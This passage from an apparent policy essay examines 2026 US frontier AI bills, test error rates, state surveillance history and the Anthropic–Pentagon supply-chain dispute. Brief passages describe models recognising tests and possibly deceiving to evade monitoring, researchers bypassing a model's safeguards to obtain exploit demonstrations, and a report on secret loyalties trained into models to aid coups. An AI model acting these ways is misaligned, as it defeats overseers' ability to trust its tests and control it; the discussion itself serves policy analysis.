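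A developer could therefore lose about six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. It could go to court earlier only to claim that the law itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. This gives one official a large power, though six weeks is short compared with the indefinite wait an unanswered licence application can cause. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* notes that Anthropic's draft bill would instead involve a judge from the start.

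The FRONTIER Act also has two features that resemble licensing. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to register before it could build or operate a frontier model, by filing a statement of its owners and contacts and paying a fee. Officials could not reject the statement on the grounds that the model was dangerous. The bill would also license the independent evaluators that the biggest developers must hire. To get a licence, an evaluator would have to prove its independence from the industry and have its testing methods approved. It would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

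Senate negotiators have discussed a different arrangement. Stan, relaying a Reuters report, describes a draft that would impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. If the government blocked a company's model, the company could challenge the decision in federal court. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators were also debating whether the Commerce Secretary could request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

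A duty of care lets the developer choose its precautions, and any dispute is about whether that choice was reasonable. The blocking power in the draft would be close to a licence if developers had to wait for the government's verdict before releasing a model, and a stop order if they could release it unless the government objected. The reported terms leave this open. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, and they disagreed about who should run the tests.

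A fourth measure, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a slowdown or shutdown in emergencies such as a loss of control, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Companies would have to report certain incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut down their systems. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

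This bill's coverage is oddly narrow. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and the company providing it to customers took in $500 million or more from that system in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue test would exempt a new system during its first months on sale. The bill also covers only systems that companies offer to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. That attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it, although the FRONTIER Act's stop orders could have.

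| Instrument | Who decides | Standard | Review | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | The developer decides whether to take part; the NSA director decides which models qualify | Hacking ability, on classified tests | None, as officials cannot block a model | Signed June 2; needs no vote in Congress |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Departmental hearing, then federal court | Not enacted; Trahan has proposed changes |
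| Senate draft | Federal government, with the extent of its power unsettled | Model judged unsafe; developers owe a duty of care | Federal court | Not enacted; no agreed final bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | DHS | Emergency such as loss of control | Ordinary lawsuit against an agency, unless the statute provides otherwise | Not enacted; in a House committee in late November |

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on July 23, the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) found ten days later that the full text was still missing. The Senate talks have moved more slowly than participants hoped. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill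 gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a safety bill the following week, and Stan wrote on September 14 that the negotiators had published no text. Lieu wants the House to pass his bill before the current Congress ends on January 3, when pending bills lapse. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, sees openings for bipartisan legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain while the two parties split control of Congress and the White House.

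### Whether tests can find dangerous models

Licences and stop orders depend on someone being able to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. For some dangers this is fairly easy. For example, a tester can ask a model to break into a practice network and see whether it succeeds. Success proves that the model has the ability, but failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or a little more training.

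Developers train a general-purpose model on broad data and find out afterwards much of what it can do, which Anderljung and colleagues call the problem of unexpected capabilities. Testers may miss an ability they don't think to check for, and users may bring it out later by connecting the model to new tools. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that developers might avoid large jumps in capability between generations of models. Smaller steps would make the previous model a better guide to the new one, but a company racing its competitors has a reason to take larger ones.

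Outsiders can discover new ways to misuse a model after its release, whatever tests it passed beforehand, as the case of Anthropic's Fable 5 shows. According to Anthropic, the export controls of June 2026 followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. The Commerce Department lifted the controls within weeks, so either the risk had fallen or officials had overestimated it at first. An official deciding on a licence faces the same uncertainty about risk, without any experience of the model in use.

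Tests also become less useful as models improve. *Certified Safe* cites MMLU, a multiple-choice exam widely used to compare models. A model from before 2020 scored 32.4 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. By 2024 Google's Gemini Ultra scored 90 percent, about the same as human experts answering questions in their own fields. An exam can't distinguish the more capable models once all the leading ones score near the top, and MMLU was never designed to identify dangerous ones. If Congress had written a benchmark like that into a statute in 2020, it would have needed to amend the statute within about four years. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by leaving the methods to regulation and to the evaluators, and an official would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete.

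A model that behaves differently under test creates a worse problem. Researchers have found that leading models can often tell a test from ordinary use. This does not prove that a model will hide anything, but it makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards. Tests of aircraft wings don't have this problem, because a wing cannot recognise that it is being tested. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was unclear whether AI systems would tend to deceive people, but that it would be rash to dismiss the possibility. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to report any model that deceives them to evade monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

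Testers can reduce these problems by using several methods, monitoring models after release and giving outsiders access. Even with these measures, a pass is evidence of safety rather than proof, so a regulator can reasonably lower its estimate of the danger by an amount that depends on how often the test is wrong.

### What error rates do to a licence

In an invented example, 100 models need a licence, of which 2 are dangerous and 98 are safe. The test catches 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones, and the regulator blocks every flagged model.

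On average the regulator blocks 1.6 of the 2 dangerous models (80 percent) and 9.8 of the 98 safe ones (10 percent), and lets the other 0.4 dangerous models through. Only about 14 percent of the 11.4 models it blocks are dangerous. The test is right far more often than it is wrong, but safe models are so much more common that it blocks more of them than dangerous ones.

The regulator could test fewer models. Suppose a computing threshold reduces the number from 100 to 20 and both dangerous models are among the 20. On average, the regulator still blocks 1.6 dangerous models, but only 1.8 safe ones. This large drop in wrongly blocked models is the best argument for confining a law to the largest models. The argument fails if danger does not rise with computing power. If one of the dangerous models falls below the threshold, nobody tests it, and an average of 1.2 dangerous models reach the public.

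A second test can also help. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, blocking a model only when both tests flag it reduces wrongful blocks to about 1, but the regulator misses more dangerous models. If the regulator blocks a model when either test flags it, it misses fewer dangerous models but wrongly blocks more safe ones.

| Invented rule | Dangerous models blocked | Safe models blocked | Dangerous models released |
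|---|---|---|---|
| One test for all 100 models | 1.6 | 9.8 | 0.4 |
| Test only 20, including both dangerous models | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Test only 20, including one dangerous model | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Two tests, block if both flag the model | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Two tests, block if either flags the model | 1.9 | 18.6 | 0.1 |

It is hard to make two tests of a model independent. Two laboratories that ask similar questions will make similar mistakes, and a model that conceals an ability from one will probably conceal it from the other. A useful second test has to work differently, for example by examining the model's internal workings instead of its answers. Likewise, when an evaluator refers a model to the Secretary under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary's finding is a second check only if the department does some analysis of its own.

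Blocking about six safe models for every dangerous one can be reasonable. With one test and 100 models, the policy is worthwhile if stopping a dangerous model prevents more than about six times the harm caused by blocking a safe one. Most people would accept that trade if the dangerous models were likely to kill thousands of people and a wrongful block meant a delay of several weeks. They might not if "dangerous" meant a small chance of a moderately expensive cyberattack and a block lasted for years. Stop orders that expire have an advantage here because they reduce the harm from each wrongful block.

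The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows the real error rates. Drug regulators can compare a trial's predictions with what later happened to patients, but AI regulators have no models known to cause catastrophes on which to check their tests. If the test in the example caught 20 percent of dangerous models instead of 80, it would block 0.4 dangerous models and still block 9.8 safe ones, so the regulator would see nearly the same results from either test.

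### What officials can read

Uncertain tests give officials a reason to rely on what they can easily check, such as the amount of computation, a complete file and a score on a familiar exam. Critics can object that a licence then rewards developers for looking safe on paper. A company with an unusual design may wait longer than one with an ordinary design, even if the unusual design is safer, because no one has written requirements for it. Established firms also have an advantage over newcomers because they can afford larger compliance departments. *Certified Safe* inadvertently gives this objection some support. It cites the industry's standard way of building models as a reason licensing would work, but the procedure could fit badly if someone found a better way.

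Supporters of licensing reply that other dangerous products were once just as hard for officials to assess, and became easier to assess when companies had to provide evidence. Their best example is from 1937, when the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and smell, but no one had checked whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress passed the 1938 law the following year. The case shows that the information officials need may not exist until someone requires a company to produce it.

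But a basic toxicity test would have exposed the elixir, and AI regulators have no similarly reliable test for loss of control. Drug approval also causes harm that is hard to see. Officials who approve a harmful drug can expect newspapers and legislators to blame them, but patients who die waiting for a useful drug to be approved seldom know that the delay killed them. An AI regulator would face the same incentive, and would probably block safe models more often than the balance of harms justified.

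*Certified Safe* reports that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and the paper's publication in 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. This seems to be stronger evidence for licensing, though pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics contributed to the record as well as the officials who certify aircraft. The figure also excludes the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, a model the FAA had certified, which killed 346 people in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, in an accident that had little to do with the safety of the airliner's design.

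Aircraft are also easier to certify than AI models. Engineers understand why wings break, and an approved aircraft does not gain new abilities when its owner gives it different instructions. So the comparison supports compulsory testing better than it supports an official veto. A toxicity test would have saved Massengill's customers whether the company or a government chemist had run it, as long as the company had to act on the result. A veto adds protection when a company would ignore or hide a bad result. It is worth the delay only if officials judge well enough to block more dangerous models than safe ones, or if the dangerous models they block would have done far more harm than the delay.

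## Whether the state can be trusted with tools that analyse information about people

An official who could tell dangerous models from safe ones without error might still misuse the power to decide. The custody argument is about that risk, and its defenders usually rely on some version of these claims:

1. Advanced AI lets its holder read, link and act on information about a whole population.
2. Only the state can also arrest, tax and prosecute the people it learns about.
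3. States have misused such tools before, or lost them to thieves.
4. Courts and legislatures tend to step in years after the harm.
5. Giving the state control of frontier AI therefore adds a danger of its own.

The other claims do not quite establish the conclusion, which is a comparison. Government agencies can already buy AI models and personal data, so a critic of state control has to show how much worse things would get if officials also controlled the developers. *Misalignment by design*, an essay from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, skips this step. It warns that AI could give government new means of controlling society, and concludes that Washington should generally not regulate AI. That would rule out a duty to report accidents as well as a state monopoly.

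The state could be a bad custodian of these tools in three ways. Officials might use a tool on people they have no lawful reason to watch. They might obey the law but fail to stop someone from stealing the tool or the data. Or the safeguards might depend on whoever holds office, so a new government could weaken them quickly.

### Abuse before and after the reforms of the 1970s

A Senate committee under Frank Church exposed the best-documented American abuses in 1975 and 1976, when it investigated the intelligence agencies. It found that the NSA had obtained copies of millions of private telegrams between 1947 and 1975, and that the CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973. The FBI bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms, and in 1964 it posted him a recording with an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself. The FBI also kept a list of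 at least 26,000 people to detain in a national emergency. Tax officials opened files on more than 11,000 people and groups between 1969 and 1973, and began some investigations for political reasons.

The custody argument treats the state as a special case because a private company could have opened letters or bugged a hotel room, but could not have planned mass detention or audited its critics' taxes. The abuses continued under presidents of both parties, and many lasted over a decade.

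Congress responded by creating permanent intelligence committees and passing the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which set up a secret court to approve spying inside the United States. As defenders of the state can fairly point out, the Church Committee examined agencies working almost without legal limits, so the record since 1978 is a better guide to what officials would do with AI under modern rules.

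The telephone programme is the most instructive case in that record. Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001 let the government demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. In 2006 the secret court accepted that this allowed the NSA to collect telephone companies' call records in bulk. The records listed which number called which, when, and for how long, but not what anyone said. The public learned of the programme only in June 2013, from documents that the contractor Edward Snowden gave to journalists.

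In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, reported that it could not find any case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation into a threat to the United States. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Congress had never authorised the programme, because "relevant" could not mean every record that might one day be useful. The judges did not decide whether the programme was also unconstitutional. That June Congress passed a statute to end the bulk collection, about nine years after the secret court had approved it.

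This case strongly supports the claims that legal checks arrive late and that a secret court can approve too much when it hears only the government's side. It is weaker evidence of malice, because the oversight board reported no significant intentional misuse of the system and no bad faith by the officials who ran it. Those officials collected far more than the law allowed because they thought it might help.

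There is more evidence of misuse under Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008. It lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, including their exchanges with Americans, and the FBI has searched the results for Americans' names and numbers. Ruiz (2026), in *Congress Has One Chance to Require a Warrant*, reports 3.4 million such searches in 2021 and says the government admitted to the surveillance court that the FBI had misused the power 278,000 times, in searches that affected protesters, journalists, members of Congress and donors to a congressional campaign.

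The larger figure counts search terms, not people, and more than half of them came from one investigation into attempts to hack critical infrastructure. The government's transparency reports show that the number fell to about 57,000 in 2023, after the FBI changed its software so that agents no longer searched this database by default. That change reduced searches more than years of court opinions had. An AI system could have similar defaults, but only if the people responsible for it wanted them.

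### Stolen tools and stolen files

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a set of hacking tools, including EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Former officials told the *Washington Post* that the NSA had built EternalBlue and used it for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, but many organisations had not installed it by May 12, when the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locking their files. The attack hit more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

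In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which handles records on federal employees, disclosed that hackers had stolen the background-check files of 21.5 million people and 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. Applicants for a security clearance had to list their debts, drug use and foreign contacts, and the files also covered some of their spouses. American officials suspected China, which denied involvement. The office's inspector general had warned about its security for years.

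EternalBlue is a close precedent for a frontier model because both are files, which a thief can copy without the owner noticing. Its loss shows that a capable intelligence agency can fail to protect its most sensitive software. It does not show that a company would have guarded it better, and in 2017 hackers took the personal details of about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax. On the risk of theft alone, these cases favour keeping fewer dangerous files over moving them between companies and the state.

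Government ownership could raise or lower the number of files. A single national project might protect one model better than several companies protect their own. But it would also be every foreign intelligence service's top target, and a breach would expose everything at once.

### Safeguards that depend on who holds office

The oversight board that found the telephone programme useless later became unable to do the same work. Trump fired all three of its Democratic members shortly after he returned to office in 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026). In May 2025, the FBI closed the internal office that audited searches under Section 702.

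Politicians tend to return to the argument that the state can't be trusted with these tools when they lose power. According to Mother Jones, Trump urged Republicans to "KILL" the surveillance law in 2024, while Democrats largely supported renewing it and President Biden signed the renewal. By April 2026, Trump was demanding an extension without amendments, and all but four House Democrats opposed it. The technology had improved in those two years, but one Democratic staff member attributed the change mainly to who was president.

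Whether the state can be trusted with these tools depends as much on who is appointed to oversee them as on the statutes. In June 2026 Trump named Bill Pulte, a federal housing regulator, as acting director of national intelligence. Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued on Techdirt's *fisa* page that the choice strengthened the case for reform, since the 2004 law that created the post requires extensive national security expertise. His organisation had also wanted a warrant rule under better-qualified directors.

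Section 702 had an expiry date, which is supposed to protect against this problem. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that the House failed to pass a short extension on June 11, 2026, before leaving for a recess. The law lapsed the next day. Mike Masnick, on Techdirt's *backdoor searches* page, blames Trump's attempt to tie the renewal to a voting bill that could not pass. If he is right, the law lapsed more because of a failed bargain than because of privacy objections. The lapse did not stop the spying, because the surveillance court had approved the programme's annual certifications in March and the lapsed law lets collection under them continue, apparently until about March 2027.

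For AI this is the most worrying of the three failures, because a statute cannot easily prevent it. Congress can ban political surveillance and secure the servers, but it cannot choose who will hold office in 2035. Private companies also change hands, and a new chief executive can drop an old promise, but customers and staff can leave for a rival company, whereas the country has no rival government.

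### Surveillance without many loyal staff

Mass surveillance used to require a great many people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 for a population of some 16 million, or roughly one for every 180 people, and an even larger number of part-time informers. Even so, it could not read everything. A force that size is also a risk to the government it serves, since any employee may leak information, work slowly or refuse orders.

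AI removes most of that labour. Suppose a government has obtained every message sent by a million people, each of whom sends 50 a day. If one person can read 2,000 messages a day, reading them all would take 25,000 people. Now suppose a small language model reads them instead, at 10 cents per million tokens, about the price of the cheapest commercial models in 2025. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. If the average message is 40 tokens long, the model would read 2 billion tokens a day for $200. At the same rate, reading the messages of 330 million people would cost $66,000 a day. Collecting and storing the messages would cost more than reading them.

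A model that scanned the messages of a million people would make mistakes. If it read 50 messages a day from each person and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would produce 5,000 false alarms a day. A government that cared about justice would need staff to check them, but a government might skip the checks if it wanted to frighten people.

AI also changes what officials can do with the data they have. Ruiz points out that agencies once searched large datasets mainly for particular investigations, and that AI lets them run surveillance continuously. In a statement quoted in KIOS's *Your data is everywhere. The government is buying it without a warrant* (2026), Amodei warned that AI could turn records that can be bought into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life". He had a stake in this argument because Anthropic was then refusing the Pentagon's terms for using its models, but whether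 AI can combine records this way does not depend on his motives.

The same technology could help overseers. Unlike a Stasi informer, a computer system can log every search it makes, and an auditor could use AI to go through the logs. This would work only where an auditor still existed and could get access.

### The data the government buys

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a judge's warrant to carry out a search. For decades the courts held, under what lawyers call the third-party doctrine, that people gave up this protection for records they had handed to a business, such as cheques given to a bank or numbers dialled through a telephone company.

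In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to extend the third-party doctrine to records showing which masts a mobile phone has used. Prosecutors had obtained 127 days of these records to place Timothy Carpenter near a series of robberies. The Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining even seven days of them was a search, so the government would generally need a warrant. The majority reasoned that the records revealed nearly everywhere a person went, and that people do not share them by choice in any ordinary sense.

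The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a robbery in Virginia in May 2019, police got a warrant ordering Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the scene. The government argued that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that the Fourth Amendment applies regardless of how much data the police collect, and that people do not give up their privacy by using ordinary phone services. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

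The dates support the claim that legal checks come late. Google received 982 such warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved the data onto users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer these warrants. The ruling came on June 29, 2026, seven years after the robbery and nearly a year after Google had ended the practice at issue.

In both cases the government compelled a company to hand over records. It can also buy similar records from data brokers, which collect location data from weather apps, games and online advertising and resell it. Resch, in *Surveillance for Sale*, found no court that had directly decided whether such a purchase counts as a search. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute at New York University, lists the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Defense Department and the Internal Revenue Service among the agencies that have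 reportedly bought location data. At a Senate hearing in March 2026, FBI director Kash Patel declined to promise that the bureau would stop buying it, saying that the purchases were lawful and had produced valuable intelligence.

The government's best argument for buying the data is that it forces nobody. Brokers offer the data to advertisers, and it would be odd if advertisers could buy something that the police could not. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology compares the practice to paying a landlord $100 for a key in order to search a tenant's home. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a landlord has no right to sell entry, whereas a broker may hold its records lawfully. But the tenant and the phone owner can both complain that somebody else consented for them. Kagan's reasoning about phone users fits purchases well, though a future court could still distinguish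 purchases on the ground that the seller was willing.

Brokers usually sell location records without names. As KIOS explains, software can show where a phone is at night and during working hours, which is often enough to identify the owner. An analyst can do this for one phone in an afternoon, but AI could do it for every phone in the records and add any other data the government has bought.

Congress could close the gap by requiring a warrant for purchases. Members of both parties proposed this in 2026 in the Government Surveillance Reform Act, but Resch reports that no law that passed included it. Don Bell of the Constitution Project told CyberScoop that *Chatrie* had shown the need for such a statute. Anyone who takes the custody argument seriously has a strong reason to want one, whatever they think of licensing, because it would make official abuse less likely under any form of AI regulation,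 or with none.

### Whether anyone else is a safer custodian

Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer, makes the broadest case against government in a 2024 essay, *AI Regulation is Unsafe*. He argues that governments are poorly suited to guard against either people misusing AI or AI pursuing its own goals. In his view, politicians have strong incentives to think in the short term, to compete violently with other states and to favour small, well-organised groups. Most victims of a global catastrophe would live in other countries or in the future, so they cannot vote in these politicians' elections. He therefore expects governments to advance AI for their own purposes, including military ones, while regulating its harmless uses.

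Much of this is right about incentives, but it describes only governments. AI companies also ignore most of the harm they might do to foreigners and future generations, and they answer to investors every quarter. Tabarrok would need to show that governments are worse than companies, but for catastrophic risk he mostly shows that they are bad. His point about military competition is the strongest, since companies do not usually have armies. It is a strong objection to a state building frontier AI, but a much weaker one to a state requiring companies to publish test results.

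Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who took part in the discussion of Tabarrok's essay, later proposed milder measures. In an October 2024 article for *Time*, he and the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that developers disclose dangerous capabilities when they find them, publish the goals they train their models to follow and their arguments that a model is safe, and protect employees who report problems. None of these measures would give the government control of a model. Kokotajlo is also not optimistic about joint control. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he published with four co-authors in 2025, a small committee of company executives and government officials comes to oversee the world's most powerful systems.

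In his June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer argues for keeping the technology spread out across many competing models, which he says protects the public against anyone who wants to control information. He also argues that a government stake in the developers would turn choices about content into political decisions. He gives two recent examples. The Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage of the Iran war.

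The steel example gives reason to doubt that a government shareholder would stay passive. Thierer's remedy of leaving things alone would also leave a great deal of power in few hands, because so few companies build frontier models.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that anyone who seizes power has always needed help from people such as soldiers, clerks and engineers, who can refuse and sometimes do. AI could make these people unnecessary in several ways. A head of state could replace them with systems built to obey him personally. An insider at a developer could train a secret loyalty into a model that could persist after an army or ministry adopted the model. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan and hack better than anyone who might stop them.

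A president could do some of these things and a chief executive could do others, so the report gives no reason to trust companies. Davidson and colleagues recommend that both governments and developers forbid their systems to help with a coup, let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and share access to powerful capabilities among several institutions. All this is a forecast, since nobody has carried out a coup of this kind and the more dramatic versions need systems well beyond those of 2025. But the mechanism is plausible, because companies are already trying to replace staff with AI.

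When developers are private, an official who wants to use a model unlawfully needs the agreement of a company that can refuse and go to court. If the government owns every frontier developer, the people who would have to refuse the order are in the same chain of command as the person giving it. Private ownership does offer some protection, but it is limited because an official turned down by one company can try its competitors.

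Firms also spy and leak, which weakens the custody argument but does not defeat it, because data brokers cannot arrest anyone, even though they watch more people than most police forces do. Their records become most dangerous when a government agency buys them, which is a reason to regulate the sale of those records as well as the agencies that buy them.

### Holding a model and forbidding one

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Defenders of state custody can cite this impressive restraint, but it probably does not carry over to surveillance. A government can read its citizens' messages every day without anyone noticing, but it cannot use a nuclear weapon secretly and has little use for one against them. Governments also have a poor record of preventing the theft of nuclear secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed bomb designs to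 the Soviet Union, which tested its first weapon in 1949.

A better reply is that a government can forbid something without owning it. The FDA blocks drugs without making them, and a Commerce Secretary could order a company to switch off a model without having a copy of it. Officials would then have no model to use against the public, and a spy would have none to steal from them. The custody argument therefore fails as an objection to state control in general. It is a strong objection to total state control and a weaker one to partial ownership, which usually gives officials less say over the models.

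It is harder to judge whether the state can be trusted to test AI models. The NSA, which reportedly lost EternalBlue, has a central role in the voluntary reviews under the June 2026 executive order. The risk depends largely on how the tests are run. If officials run them on the developer's computers, they have no copy of the model to lose, but they may still learn about flaws that they would rather exploit than report. The FRONTIER Act's independent evaluators would keep more of this work outside government.

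Licences and stop orders carry one danger from the custody argument. Carr's commission licenses but does not own the television stations whose coverage he complained about, and the licences gave him something to threaten. An official who could halt a model might demand that the developer change its answers or hand over its users' conversations. Narrow grounds for an order and quick access to a judge would reduce that danger, but keeping models out of government buildings would not.

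Requiring developers to publish safety plans and report accidents gives officials information about companies but hardly any about the public. The exception is an accident report that includes what users typed. A statute could let developers remove names and private messages from such reports before filing them.

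## Overreach and the dispute between the US government and Anthropic

Officials can overreach by acting without authority, punishing critics, or using an existing power for a new purpose. Suppose a tax office has the power to inspect business accounts. An inspector who searches a private home acts without authority, and one who audits a newspaper because of its editorials punishes a critic. If the office gives its files to the army to help find conscripts, it uses its power for a new purpose.

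Courts find some claims of overreach easier to decide than others. A judge can decide whether an official had authority by comparing the order with the statute, but to decide whether he punished a critic, the judge has to work out why he acted. Using a statute for a new purpose may be lawful, because legislators often write broad words and judges usually apply them, even to cases nobody foresaw.

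Anthropic and its supporters accused the US government of all three in 2026. Two federal courts ruled on the dispute that summer and autumn and reached opposite results.

### From a contract to a blacklist

The two sides agree on most of the facts, which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out on August 27 in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had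 no technical way to enforce them and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a new contract clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. By February 2026 the dispute was public. Amodei had discussed the dangers in an essay and a newspaper interview, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered his department to put the clause into every AI contract.

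On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which lets an agency exclude a supplier's products on national security grounds. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

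The next afternoon Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though some had up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to make the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, that would have stopped a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to write advertisements.

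Hegseth made formal designations under two statutes on March 3, and Anthropic received the letters the following day. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that they were "very close" to a deal.

### The wording of the two statutes

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. One designation rested on section 3252 of title 10, the part of the US Code that covers the armed forces. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, Congress enacted the section after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified Pentagon networks. The other designation rested on section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security across the government. Both statutes define a supply chain risk by listing harmful acts, beginning with sabotage, but the details differ.

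| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Became law | 2011 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Last item in the list of acts | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| What it protects | National security systems | Government information technology more widely |
| Court that heard Anthropic's case | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
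| Result | Anthropic won on August 27 | Anthropic lost on September 25 |

Either statute lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its own purchases, including as a subcontractor, but neither gives Hegseth power over a contractor's unrelated business.

### Lin's judgment

The lack of authority was therefore the easiest part of the case. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute supported the ban on all commercial activity, and argued instead that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. Lin replied that a cabinet secretary had issued the order with immediate effect and never withdrawn it. Anthropic lost its related claim that the president had no power to tell agencies to stop using its products, because it had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority.

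The claim that the government had punished a critic was harder to establish. The First Amendment forbids officials to retaliate against people for protected speech. A company has to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's action, and the government can then avoid liability by proving that it would have acted the same way regardless. Lin relied heavily on what officials had written. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Trump called it a "radical left, woke company". In the memorandum justifying the designation, Michael complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

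The government answered that it had acted because Anthropic refused its terms, and that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without being penalised. This is a serious answer, since the ban came only after the refusal. Lin rejected it partly because the same restrictions had applied for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and praised its work. The government's lawyers had also weakened their case by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of the contract. If so, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the danger, so the refusal could not fully explain the designation.

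She also found very little evidence of a danger. The government's whole rationale was in Michael's four-page memorandum, dated March 2, three days after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic showed, and the government did not dispute, that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued that a later version could contain hidden sabotage. The Pentagon tests each version and decides whether to install it, and Lin noted that many other software suppliers could attempt the same thing.

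The officials had also skipped steps. Pentagon regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract. Congress was entitled to an account of the milder measures the Pentagon had considered, but Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees did not contain one.

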